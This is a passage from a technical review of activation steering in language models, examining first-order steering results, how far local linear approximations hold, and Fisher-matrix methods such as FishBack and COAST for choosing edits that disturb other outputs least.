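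They tested three styles: answering through laboured analogies, answering in bullet points, and using grandiose archaic language. For each style they trained adapters on about 10,000 synthetic examples, then steered three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters at a single layer, with every combination of the styles on or off. They used classifiers with over 99 percent accuracy on held-out text to check whether each response showed the intended style. Averaged over models and styles, First-Order Steering succeeded 46.4 percent of the time with HeRD-Merging and 42.6 percent with task arithmetic. The best competing method, Linear-AcT, which fits an input-dependent linear map to the activations, reached 30.3 percent, and CAA, which adds a fixed vector, reached 27.4 percent. ODESteer and RE-Control, which follow the gradient of a learned score, reached only 23.2 and 12.9 percent, so a context-dependent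 gradient does not always beat a fixed vector.

The averages conceal large differences between models. In the table, all figures are percentages of responses that showed the intended style.

| Model | First-order, HeRD, one layer | First-order, task arithmetic, one layer | Best competing steering method | First-order, HeRD, all layers | HeRD adapters merged into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
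| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7 | 55.4 | 25.4 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 42.5 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 35.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0 | 31.8 | 31.3 | 34.3 | 68.5 |

Most of First-Order Steering's lead over other steering methods comes from its results on Qwen. On Gemma the lead is 0.7 points, and on Mistral ODESteer produced bullet points more reliably than either first-order version. Analogies were hard for every method to produce. First-Order Steering produced them in 42 percent of Qwen's responses but in 0.5 percent of Gemma's.

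Kunda and colleagues describe their vectors as more accurate for both single and combined behaviours, but these scores pool the two. Each style's score covers the style alone, its two pairings and all three styles together, so three-quarters of it comes from combinations. HeRD-Merging's gain over task arithmetic must come from the combinations, because its formula gives the same edit as task arithmetic for a single style. The classifiers also measure only style, not whether the answer is correct.

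The last two columns show how much steering loses relative to the weight change it approximates. With the adapters in the weights, HeRD-Merging reached 92.4 percent on Qwen, and the steering vectors at all layers scored about 11 points lower. The gap was 34 points on Gemma and 43 on Mistral. Mistral did worse with vectors at every layer than at one, with analogies dropping from 16.6 percent to 0.3. The gap combines the error from dropping the expansion's remainder with the error from replacing each prompt's derivatives with an average, and the style scores don't show how much each contributes.

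## How far a local approximation holds

J and G describe how a network responds near one activation, but an edit moves the activation away from that point. "Locally linear" can mean three different things when applied to a language model, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

People who call a language model locally linear may mean that its Jacobians are similar across prompts, so we could compute one and reuse it. They may instead mean that each layer's Jacobian predicts the layer's response to a slightly different input with only a small remainder. Or they may mean that the final output changes in proportion to the edit's size, α. We need this third property to predict the effect of an edit of a given size from a first derivative.

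Similar Jacobians across prompts don't guarantee that the output will change in proportion to an edit. Let f(x) = x + sin(2πx)/π, and suppose every prompt gives a whole-number value of x. The slope is 3 at all these points, so the Jacobians agree exactly. Yet moving from x = 0 to x = 1 raises f by only 1, not the 3 expected from the slope. The slope changes between whole numbers, and even turns negative, but none of the prompts give values of x there.

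Small linear approximation errors in each layer don't guarantee that the output responds proportionally to an edit, because the errors can compound. If each of 30 layers amplifies an edit by 3 percent more than its Jacobian predicts, the edit comes out about 2.4 times as large as predicted. The output may also respond proportionally over a wide range of edit sizes for one prompt even if the Jacobian is quite different for another.

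### Comparing Jacobians across prompts

Skifstad and colleagues wanted to compute each layer's Jacobian once and reuse it for every prompt, because recomputing it for each generated token would take too long. To check whether this was reasonable, they took 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, all for the last token position, and compared every pair.

In each Jacobian, a few singular values were much larger than the rest, so they compared only the top m singular directions. For two Jacobians W and X, let the columns of U_W be the top m left singular vectors of W, let Σ_W be the diagonal matrix of its m largest singular values, and define U_X and Σ_X likewise. The similarity score is

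sim(W, X) = ‖(U_WΣ_W)ᵀ(U_XΣ_X)‖_* / (‖Σ_W‖_F × ‖Σ_X‖_F)

The norm marked with a star is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and the norm marked F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when both layers respond mainly along the same output directions. The number m must be much smaller than the number of coordinates, because two subspaces that each fill nearly the whole space overlap regardless of the matrices.

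The alignment scores reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers for prompts on unrelated subjects, and were lower in the middle layers. They were more even across layers for prompts about a single concept, clouds, at around 0.5 in the middle. Skifstad and colleagues compared these scores with those of random orthogonal matrices to show how much alignment arises by chance. They report consistent results on other models.

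This is good evidence that a layer's largest responses tend to lie along similar directions whatever the prompt. But the score leaves out the right singular vectors, which determine which edits cause those responses. Two Jacobians that respond along the same output direction to completely different edits would score 1, as would J and 3J, or J and −J. A whole layer is unlikely to reverse an edit, since the residual stream carries the edit past the layer unchanged, but Jacobians with a high score could still differ in the size of the response or in the edits that trigger it. The scores are also lowest in the middle layers, where many steering methods make their edits.

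### The remainder of a single layer

Skifstad and colleagues also examined how well a layer's Jacobian predicts its response to an edit. If the layer is smooth, the prediction error r satisfies ‖r(δ)‖ ≤ ½L‖δ‖² for small edits δ and some constant L. Suppose L = 0.02 and the Jacobian preserves the length of the edit. For an edit of length 5, the error is at most 0.25, or 5 percent of the predicted response. For an edit of length 50, the bound rises to 25, or 50 percent. So even a small L guarantees an accurate prediction only for edits up to a certain length.

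They estimated L by running Gemma-2-2B many times while steering its activations towards a planned path. At each layer they calculated 2‖r‖/‖δ‖² for every run and kept the largest value. They used these values to bound how far the activations could stray from the path. In ten test runs, the actual deviation stayed below the bound at every layer.

The result supports the theory behind the method more than it shows that the remainders are small, because an upper bound can hold even when it is far above the actual error. The runs also used a feedback controller that corrected deviations at each layer, so errors had less chance to build up than after a single uncorrected edit. The test concerned activations, whereas most people who steer a model care about its output.

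### When only the softmax is nonlinear

The output can respond nonlinearly to an edit even if every layer is linear. In the three-token model, the softmax is the only nonlinear step, yet the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence is inaccurate for large edits.

| Step in (x, y) | Change in log-odds of A over B, predicted | True change | KL divergence, predicted | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
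| (0.15, 0.15) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.0096 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

For the two small steps, the errors are 3.6 and 7.5 percent of the prediction. They roughly double when the step doubles, as expected from the cubic error in Wang and colleagues' result. At (3, 3) the prediction is 2.5 times too high, and the probability of B has dropped from 0.333 to 0.001. The step raises A and C equally, so a further step can do little except reduce B's remaining probability. From there on, the KL divergence grows only in proportion to the step, while the formula predicts growth with the square of the step.

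The effect of the same edit is therefore perfectly linear when we measure the log-odds, but far from its predicted size when we measure the KL divergence. When we report a validity radius, we have to specify the output measure as well as the activation and the direction of the edit.

### A formula for the validity radius

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives a way to estimate this radius from derivatives at the starting point. Its output measure is the model's loss on the next token, and its author considers edits αv along one direction v at a time. If g, c and t are the first, second and third derivatives of the loss with respect to α, the loss changes by approximately

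gα + cα²/2 + tα³/6

The linear term gives a fair description as long as the other two are small beside it. The author sets their combined size equal to a chosen fraction τ of the linear term. Dividing both sides by α gives

|c|α/2 + |t|α²/6 = τ|g|

and the validity radius is the positive solution,

α* = (3/|t|) × [√(c²/4 + 2τ|g||t|/3) − |c|/2]

With g = 1, c = 2, t = 6 and τ = 0.5, the equation becomes α + α² = 0.5, so α* is about 0.37. A stricter tolerance of τ = 0.1 reduces α* to 0.09. Each of the three derivatives takes about one differentiation pass, so the calculation adds little to the compute needed to find the direction.

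The formula adds the absolute values of the quadratic and cubic terms, so it underestimates how far the approximation holds when the terms have opposite signs and partly cancel. If t were −6 in this example, the combined correction would not reach half the linear term until α = 1.37, but the formula would still give 0.37.

In other cases it isn't cautious enough, because it ignores everything beyond the cubic term. The three-token model shows this for the KL divergence, which has no linear term, so we have to compare the cubic term with the quadratic one. For a step (s, s), the expansion begins

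KL ≈ 4s²/9 − 8s³/81

The cubic term reaches 10 percent of the quadratic one at s = 0.45. The true error reaches 10 percent sooner, at s = 0.39, because the later terms add to it. The LessWrong post likewise describes the radius as a limit on the quadratic and cubic corrections, not on the full error of the real model.

The radius can also be short just because the slope is small. In the example, reducing g from 1 to 0.1 shortens the radius from 0.37 to 0.05, although the curvature hasn't changed. When the slope is that small, other terms outweigh the linear term after a very small step.

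### Measured and predicted radii

The author tested the formula on eight models. Six were transformers: Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, Gemma 2 2B, and Pythia with 160 million and 1.4 billion. The other two, Mamba1-130M and Mamba2-130M, don't use attention. Each model received 120 inputs, and the directions came from seven methods, with random directions for comparison. For every direction and input, the author calculated the radius from the formula, then increased the edit's strength to find the largest value at which the response still passed a linearity test.

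The predicted and measured radii correlated on every model, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.80, excluding cases in which the experiment couldn't resolve a radius. The formula therefore accounts for between about a quarter and nearly two-thirds of the variation in the measured radius, depending on the model. This makes it useful for telling robust directions from fragile ones, but a correlation doesn't show that the predicted radii are accurate. On Gemma, predictions using all three derivatives fit the measurements clearly better than predictions using the slope alone. The Pythia and Mamba samples were too small to show whether the same holds for those models.

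The author also tested α = 1, where the steering vector is added exactly as the method produced it. Across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, the response failed the linearity test on 52 to 100 percent of inputs, with a median of 92 percent. In a broader summary covering all eight models, the median was 89 percent and the range was 39 to 100 percent.

These percentages describe common practice more than the networks themselves. Raw steering vectors differ in length, so a multiplier of 1 produces edits of different sizes, and the author found that some methods' directions stay within the radius much more often than others. An edit that fails the test may still do what its designer wanted, but the slope at the starting point no longer explains the result.

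### How much attribution patching misses

Researchers often use the same linear approximation to find the parts of a model that matter for some behaviour. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes, which takes a separate run for every activation they test. Attribution patching replaces these runs with one gradient calculation. It estimates the effect of copying each activation as the gradient multiplied by the difference between the two activations.

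If the linear approximation fails for steering edits of this size, attribution patching should be inaccurate too. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* reports that, across three model families, attribution patching at a multiplier of 1 captured between 23 and 47 percent of the true effect in every combination of model and layer with a clear enough signal.

People mostly use attribution patching to rank activations and decide which ones to test properly. Estimates that were always 35 percent of the true effect would still give the right ranking. But the shortfall varied across models and layers, so one layer could rank above another merely because its estimates are less distorted.

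The error is also in the opposite direction from the error in the three-token model, where the local formula predicted too much change because less and less probability was left for the softmax to shift. Here the gradient predicted too little change, so the response must have grown more than proportionally with the edit.

### Why the radius depends on the direction

One radius per activation might be enough if curvature were the same in all directions. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* measured curvature in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using the Hessian of a loss with respect to the steering vector. The loss is the negative log-probability of a single token that signals the intended behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, averaged over 12 prompts. The researchers estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues from differences between gradients, without building the matrix,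 which took about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics card.

They covered 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, ignoring signs, ranged from 50 for sentiment at layer 14 of Qwen to 3,727 for sycophancy at layer 16 of Llama. These ratios are probably underestimates. The method ran for only 40 iterations, which resolve the largest eigenvalues much better than those near zero, and Wang and colleagues' exact calculation on GPT-2 Small gave ratios in the tens of millions for G.

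A direction with 3,727 times the curvature of another usually has a steeper slope too, so its radius may be less than 3,727 times shorter. If the later layers amplify one direction k times as much as another, and most of the curvature comes from the softmax, then the slope is about k times as large and the curvature about k² times as large. The radius is therefore shorter by a factor of about k, which is about 61 for a curvature ratio of 3,727.

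Most steering vectors mix sensitive and insensitive directions. In these experiments, typically 1 to 5 percent of the squared length of the difference-of-means vector lay along the 15 directions of highest curvature. Even 5 percent can account for most of the curvature along the vector. If the curvature is 1,000 in the sensitive directions and 1 elsewhere, the sensitive part contributes 50 and the rest contributes 0.95. Subtracting the sensitive part lowers the upper bound on the vector's curvature from the largest eigenvalue to the largest one remaining, a reduction of up to 12 times with a median of 4. The paper presents these figures as reductions in the vector's curvature itself, but the actual reduction for a given vector could be smaller or larger.

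In some work on steering, "curvature" refers to the shape of the region where a model's natural activations lie. If that region is curved, a straight edit eventually leaves it, even if the network's response along the line is perfectly linear. *Curveball Steering* (2026) therefore fits a curved surface to a sample of activations, using a polynomial version of principal component analysis, and moves along that surface. On models of up to 4 billion parameters, this steered more reliably than straight edits, especially for concepts whose activations were strongly curved. This finding is about where to move the activations, while the validity radius concerns how well derivatives predict the network's response along the way.

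### Flat regions and sudden transitions

A local approximation can also fail because almost nothing happens near the starting point and a great deal happens further on. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found this pattern by moving gradually from the activation of one prompt to that of another. They took activations A and B after the first layer, at the last token of each prompt, and ran the first prompt with A replaced by

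A + s(B − A)

for 50 values of s between 0 and 1. At each value they measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved from its unedited state.

In one pair of prompts, the first was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the second replaced "very" with "in". Along the path, the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier seen the same pattern in GPT-2. The difference in logits between the two prompts' top predictions changed in a similar way, so the jump affected which word the model would produce. For prompts with similar meanings, such as one about a cloud of mist and another about a cloud of dust, the output changed almost evenly along the path.

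Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The transitions were steeper in larger models. Models with random weights showed nearly straight lines, and the transitions sharpened during training. Janiak and colleagues also mapped two-dimensional slices through activation space, each containing the activations of three prompts. Early in training the output changed smoothly across a slice, but later the slice divided into regions with increasingly sharp boundaries.

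A simple S-shaped curve shows what such a transition does to a Taylor expansion. Let

f(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(s − 0.5)))

which rises from almost 0 at s = 0 to almost 1 at s = 1, with most of the increase near the middle. The slope at s = 0 is 0.0009, so the linear approximation predicts a total rise of 0.0009. Adding the quadratic and cubic terms increases the prediction to 0.07. The true rise is 0.9999.

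With τ = 0.5, the formula gives a validity radius of s = 0.04, close to the true value of 0.038. We can take this as a warning that the linear approximation may fail for larger edits, but we can't use it to predict that there is a jump, or that it occurs at s = 0.5. Derivatives at the starting point contain almost no usable information about a boundary that far away, so the practical way to find it is to run the model on larger edits.

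If attribution patching starts inside a stable region, it should underestimate the effect of a replacement that crosses the region's boundary. This would explain why it captured less than half of the true effect in the LessWrong tests, although nobody seems to have checked whether those replacements crossed a boundary. Stable regions would also produce the situation in the sine example, where every prompt has a similar Jacobian and the important changes happen where there are no prompts.

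Stable regions are larger than one might expect from a network's individual components. Earlier work divided piecewise linear networks into polytopes, regions within which the network is exactly linear. The boundary between two polytopes is where a gate in an MLP changes sign. Janiak and colleagues counted these sign changes in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B and found hundreds or thousands on paths that appeared to cross only one boundary between stable regions. Most sign changes must therefore have little effect on the output, and a linear approximation can stay useful well outside the polytope where it is exact.

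It is less clear how often steering runs into these transitions. A path between two prompts' activations ends at an activation the model produces naturally, while adding a steering vector may produce an activation that no prompt would. The main experiments also edited the first layer, whereas most steering is applied to later layers. When Janiak and colleagues edited layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump near the middle.

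The choice of model seems to matter too. The researchers had seen similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but describe Gemma as a notable exception. Gemma-2-2B may therefore be an unusually favourable case for a local approximation, and Skifstad and colleagues used it for their most detailed Jacobian comparison. Larger models also had sharper transitions, which is a further reason for caution because Janiak and colleagues compared no models above 7 billion parameters.

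### Using the radius to choose a strength

An edit outside the validity radius may still be the best one available. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* includes two experiments in which the author used the radius to set an edit's strength, and the results differed.

The first experiment used the unlearning task from SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many candidate features. The task is to remove specific dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping its general abilities above a set minimum. The standard method pushes the activations along ten feature directions with a fixed strength. The author replaced that strength with the radius and tried several tolerances.

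The standard method removed the dangerous knowledge and kept the model's general abilities above the minimum. The radius-based edits removed less of the knowledge and lowered general ability below the minimum at every tolerance. The strength that worked was 3.1 times the radius at the loosest tolerance and 53.7 times at the strictest. The next higher strengths, 25 to 430 times the radius, did too much damage. So the successful edit was well outside the range where the linear approximation holds, and only trial and error could have found it.

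Edits within the radius removed too little, which makes sense because unlearning has to overwhelm what the model knows, and a nearly linear response may never do that. They also did more general damage than a much stronger edit, which is more surprising. This may be because the radius varies from input to input, which makes the edit inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The second experiment used persona vectors, which steer a chat model's character traits, and tested 15 prompts each for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the responses from a radius-based edit and the strongest fixed multiplier on the size of the effect and the coherence of the text. The radius-based edit won on both for 37 of the 45 prompts.

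That number depends heavily on the judge. It fell to 21 of 45 with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a much smaller model, and was 29 when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged its own responses. The fixed multiplier didn't necessarily win the other 24 comparisons under Mistral, because each method could have been better on one criterion. The comparison was also against the strongest multiplier, which is the most likely to make the text incoherent. Beating it shows that adapting the strength can prevent excessive edits, but not that the radius does better than a moderate fixed strength tuned on a few examples.

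## Choosing the direction that disturbs other outputs least

In the three-token model, any edit (x, y) with x + y = 0.6 raises the log-odds of A over B by 0.6, but these edits affect C differently. A real activation has thousands of coordinates instead of two, so far more edits have the same effect on the target. Once we choose a measure of disturbance, such as the KL divergence an edit causes, we can calculate which of these edits minimizes it.

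### The cheapest edit for a given concept change

Let q be the gradient of the target score and ρ the concept change we want. Let M be a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues that sets the cost of an edit, ½ δᵀMδ. The problem is to

minimise ½ δᵀMδ subject to qᵀδ = ρ

A Lagrange multiplier ν combines the cost and the constraint in one expression:

½ δᵀMδ − ν(qᵀδ − ρ)

At the minimum, the derivative of this expression with respect to δ is zero, so Mδ = νq and δ = νM⁻¹q. Putting this into the constraint gives ν = ρ / (qᵀM⁻¹q), and therefore

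δ = ρ M⁻¹q / (qᵀM⁻¹q)

The edit costs ρ² / (2qᵀM⁻¹q), so doubling the concept change quadruples the cost.

If M is the identity matrix I, the penalty is half the squared length of the edit, and the formula becomes δ = ρq / ‖q‖², a plain gradient step. This step therefore has the smallest penalty if edits of equal length are penalized equally in every direction. For any other M, multiplying by M⁻¹ divides each component of q by the penalty for moving in that direction. This shifts the edit towards directions that change the target but barely change the rest of the output.

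In the three-token model, q = (1, 1) and G = diag(2/3, 2/9). With M = G, M⁻¹q is (1.5, 4.5) and qᵀM⁻¹q is 6, so the edit that changes the concept by 0.6 and disturbs other outputs least is (0.15, 0.45).

| Edit | Predicted KL | True KL | Probability of A | of B | of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Plain step (0.3, 0.3) | 0.040 | 0.0370 | 0.392 | 0.215 | 0.392 |
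| Corrected step (0.15, 0.45) | 0.030 | 0.0298 | 0.437 | 0.240 | 0.324 |

The corrected step reduces the predicted KL divergence by only a quarter, but most of that divergence comes from the change we asked for. Moving probability from B to A until the log-odds reach 0.6, with C held at exactly 1/3, produces a divergence of 0.0296. The plain step adds 0.0074 to this minimum and the corrected step adds 0.0002, about 34 times less.

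Wang and colleagues prove that any other edit reaching the same target disturbs other outputs by ½ eᵀGe more than the optimal edit does, where e is the difference between the two edits. Here e is (0.15, −0.15) and the extra disturbance is 0.010, which is the gap between the two predictions in the table. An edit can therefore point well away from the optimal direction and still disturb other outputs almost as little, as long as e lies in directions that hardly change the output. This makes cosine similarity to the optimal direction a poor measure of an edit's quality.

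They also bound how much the correction can help. If a and b are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of G, the plain step causes at most (a + b)² / (4ab) times the minimum disturbance. For 2/9 and 2/3 this bound is 4/3, which our example reaches. How close a real edit comes to the bound depends on q. If q lies along a single eigenvector of G, then G⁻¹q points the same way as q and the correction doesn't reduce the disturbance.

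### Steering in the softmax's dual coordinates

Park and colleagues worked out the geometry for edits to the final activation, right before the unembedding. They describe the model's state both by the activation itself and by its dual coordinates, which are the average of all the tokens' unembedding vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. They steer by moving in a straight line in the dual coordinates.

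In the three-token model, the logit gradients serve as the unembedding vectors, so the dual coordinates are (p_A + 2p_C, p_A), starting at (1, 1/3). A step of t along q adds t to both coordinates, which raises p_A by t and leaves p_C unchanged, so the whole increase comes from B. We would want this for "father", "mother" and "friend". Reaching log-odds of 0.6 this way gives (x, y) = (0.172, 0.428), with C still at exactly 1/3.

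A small edit δ to the final activation changes the dual coordinates by G_Lδ, where G_L is the Fisher matrix at that layer. To move them along q, we need δ proportional to G_L⁻¹q, which is the formula's least-disturbing edit when M = G_L. The corrected step (0.15, 0.45) is a straight-line approximation to the dual path. It misses the exact end point slightly, but its cosine with the exact edit is 0.998.

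Most steering happens many layers before the unembedding, where G_L is no longer the right matrix for measuring how much an edit disturbs the model's outputs. FishBack instead uses G, the Fisher matrix of the edited layer.

### Making the formula work on a real model

FishBack measures the target concept with a fixed probe on the final activation. Wang and colleagues compute this probe from word pairs such as "run" and "runs". Backpropagating the probe's output to the edited layer gives the gradient q. In principle, G⁻¹q gives the direction, but G's tiny eigenvalues would amplify errors in q, just as small singular values amplify errors in linear relational embeddings.

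They therefore invert G + μI instead of G, with μ set to the median positive eigenvalue. Directions with eigenvalues much larger than μ keep almost their full correction, while μ prevents the inverses of small eigenvalues from becoming very large. Tying μ to the eigenvalues also makes the result independent of the units of the activation. However, adding μ weakens the correction. In the three-token model, the median is 4/9 and the step becomes (0.225, 0.375), halfway between the plain and the corrected step, with a predicted KL divergence of 0.0325.

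A second change affects the result more. The solved direction can be so nearly perpendicular to q that reaching the target would take an impractically long edit, so Wang and colleagues keep only the part of the solution perpendicular to q and combine it with q in a fixed proportion. The cosine between the applied step and q is always 0.5 (60 degrees) on the 8-billion-parameter models and 0.3 (73 degrees) on GPT-2 Small. The applied edit is therefore not the formula's minimum, but the formula still determines which way it turns away from q.

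On GPT-2 Small they compute everything exactly and repeat the calculation after each of 30 short steps. That is impossible on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, where they use three approximations:

- They compute products with G from Jacobian products, and restrict the softmax part to the 1,000 most likely tokens.
- A randomized decomposition extracts the 50 directions with the largest eigenvalues, and they invert the matrix within that subspace.
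- They compute the Jacobian once, at the starting activation. Only H and q change from step to step. Recomputing the Jacobian took about 30 times as long and gave worse results.

The decomposition takes the equivalent of roughly 280 partial forward passes per context. That is fast for an experiment on single predictions, but slow if every token of a long response needs its own edit.

Wang and colleagues justify the rank of 50 by the effective rank of G, roughly the number of directions that account for most of its weight. This effective rank was between 3 and 6 on the 8B models, but they measured it inside the 50-direction subspace, so it can't show how much of G lies outside. On GPT-2 Small, where they had the full matrix, the median effective rank ranged from 18 to 131 depending on the layer. The approximation also keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues, which are the ones an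 edit should avoid. It mostly discards the directions that disturb other outputs little, where the exact formula puts most of the edit.

In a test on small artificial softmax models, the formula's direction had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the direction that truly minimises the KL divergence, even though the steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than a bound on where the quadratic formula predicts the KL divergence accurately. The bound is a worst case, but the test still suggests that G can give the right direction for steps too large for it to predict the KL divergence reliably.

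### From total change to off-target change

The formula minimises the total KL divergence, which includes the intended change. Wang and colleagues prove that this also minimises the unintended change if the concept is separable, meaning that every word pair has the same log-odds within the pair. If "runs" is three times as likely as "run", then "walks" must be three times as likely as "walk". The distribution then splits into a choice of inflection and a choice of content, and

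total KL = (probability on the word pairs) × KL of the inflection + KL of the content

Fixing the target fixes the inflection term, so the edit with the smallest total also has the smallest content term. The three-token model has only one pair, so it is automatically separable and we could split its KL divergence into 0.0296 and a remainder. With many pairs, separability has to hold at every state the edit can reach. Wang and colleagues give an example in which it holds at the starting point but fails immediately afterwards, and they report no measurement of how nearly it holds in the models they steered.

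Their measure is also narrower than the content term. For the off-target KL divergence, they remove all the words in the pairs, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and compare them before and after the edit. This leaves out any change in the total probability of the remaining words. In the three-token model, only C remains, so its rescaled probability is always 1 and the measure is zero, even for the plain step that raises C's probability from 0.333 to 0.392.

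The paper uses a context only if the three most likely next tokens all come from the word pairs and together have a probability of at least 0.7, so the off-target KL divergence has a weight of at most 0.3 in the content term. This contradicts the paper's defence of the measure, which is that the word pairs carry a small share of the probability and the rescaled remainder therefore dominates the content term. The proof gives little assurance that FishBack minimises this divergence, and the evidence that it does comes mainly from the experiments.

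### Comparing edits that have the same effect

A method that barely changes the target concept will also change little else, so comparing side effects alone can make a weak method look precise. Wang and colleagues avoided this by first adjusting every method to produce the same change in the concept.

The experiments used three concepts: the third-person singular ("runs"), the progressive ("running") and the past tense ("ran"). Contexts came from ordinary web text, with 50 per concept and layer on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B and 100 on Qwen3-8B. In each context, every method had to raise the inflected forms' share of the word pairs' probability to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A bisection search found the step size at which each method hit the target exactly. A case counted only if both methods in a comparison reached the target.

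The baselines were CAA, ActAdd, ITI, ReFT and Representation Surgery. ActAdd uses the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. ITI takes its directions from probes on attention heads, ReFT learns its directions, and Representation Surgery fits an affine map. The most informative comparison is with FishBack's own pipeline without G, which steps along q. The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target KL divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack.

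| Compared with | GPT-2 Small, layers 3–11 | Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Same pipeline without G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best baseline in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

FishBack beat the baselines in every comparison, even when the best of the five was always picked after seeing the results. But individual cases varied a lot, and CAA did better than FishBack in 31 percent of them on GPT-2 Small and 29 percent on Qwen.

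FishBack's advantage over the baselines comes partly from q, which it computes for each context, while the baselines use fixed directions. The row without G also uses this q, so comparing it with the full method isolates the effect of G. On GPT-2 Small, G reduces the median off-target KL divergence by a factor of 1.30. The ceiling on this factor is in the millions, so G's enormous range of eigenvalues is a very poor guide to the actual benefit.

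Wang and colleagues also tested the final layer's matrix G_L at earlier layers, without the Jacobian. It caused 1.35 to 2.72 times as much off-target change as G on GPT-2 Small, and 1.41 to 3.56 times as much on Qwen. Too few cases on Llama reached all the targets to compare the two matrices. On both 8B models, the direction from G_L had a cosine of 0.90 to 0.95 with q, so it hardly corrected the gradient. These results are not evidence against steering in dual coordinates at the final layer, where Park and colleagues intended it to be used.

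### Why the gain disappears in deep layers

The table leaves out the deepest layers tested in the 8B models, layer 24 of Llama and layer 27 of Qwen, both about three-quarters of the way through the model. At these layers, FishBack had no significant advantage over stepping along q. Including the fixed baselines, only 1 of 18 comparisons was significant on Llama and 2 of 18 on Qwen, compared with 10 to 18 at each earlier layer.

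Wang and colleagues attribute this to the flattening of G. The ratio of its largest to its smallest retained eigenvalue falls threefold on Llama and fortyfold on Qwen from the earliest tested layer to the deepest, which lowers the ceiling on the gain. But on Llama the ratio is already about 4,000 at layer 16, where FishBack still helped, and it is 3,900 at layer 24. At a ratio of 3,900, the plain step can still disturb other outputs almost a thousand times as much as the minimum, so the ceiling hardly limits the gain.

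The fixed 60-degree angle may matter more. The solved direction lies about 45 degrees from q on Llama and 47 degrees on Qwen at the earliest tested layers, and 35 and 30 degrees at the deepest, but FishBack still turns the edit by 60 degrees. In the three-token model, the best angle is 27 degrees. Turning by 60 degrees gives the edit (−0.22, 0.82), with a predicted KL divergence of 0.091, which is worse than the plain step's 0.040.

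Among edits that reach the same target, the extra disturbance grows with the square of the distance from the optimum, so turning is worse than not turning once the perpendicular part is more than twice its optimal length. For a 60-degree edit, that happens when the best angle is below about 41 degrees, as it is in the deepest layers. This calculation uses median angles and predicted total disturbance, and it doesn't fit every result. At Qwen's layer 18, the solved angle is right at the threshold, yet all 18 comparisons significantly favoured FishBack. Letting the angle vary with the solution would test the explanation directly.

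### Cases that never reached the target

Comparing only the cases where both methods reached the target makes each comparison fair, but it excludes many cases. On Qwen, FishBack reached 68 to 75 percent of the targets, while the pipeline without G reached only 23 to 36 percent. The ratio of 2.45 is based on 165 of 600 cases. ActAdd reached 13 percent of the targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, so its results there come from the few contexts where it worked.

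These exclusions probably make the weaker methods look better than they are, since a method that can't reach a target would presumably disturb other outputs a lot if pushed further. They don't always favour the other methods over FishBack, though. At layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, FishBack failed to reach 9 percent of the targets, while plain gradient steps reached all of them.

The low figure for gradient steps on Qwen is odd because, to first order, no other edit of the same length raises the score more. Wang and colleagues say that the gradient advances too slowly along the concept. Either the score stops responding linearly along that path, or the search over step sizes stopped too early. If the search stopped too early, some of FishBack's advantage on Qwen is an artifact of the experimental set-up.

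The narrow range of tasks is a bigger limitation. All three concepts are verb endings, where word pairs are easy to list and a single token shows which form the model chose. Wang and colleagues argue that testing more concepts would add little, because under the quadratic model the corrected step never disturbs the outputs more than the plain one. That guarantee applies to the exact formula and the predicted total disturbance. The edit they applied points in a different direction, and the experiments measure a different quantity, so results for honesty or tone could differ from those for verb endings. Such properties also emerge over many tokens, while FishBack's cost matrix covers only one.

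### Costs based on where activations usually lie

Computing G requires derivatives of the network, but another choice of M requires only a sample of activations. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call their version COAST.

Nguyen and colleagues start from the idea that a model represents features as directions. If f is the direction of a feature we don't want to disturb, an edit δ changes the activation's alignment with f by fᵀδ. Averaging the square of this change over all such features gives δᵀΣδ, where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Because nobody can list all the features, they replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over activations h from reference text. This makes δᵀΣδ larger for edits along directions that appear often or strongly in those activations, including combinations of features that tend to occur together.

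COAST also keeps the activation's length fixed and specifies the target as a cosine. With h, the steering direction d and the new activation x all scaled to length 1, it solves

minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h) subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = c

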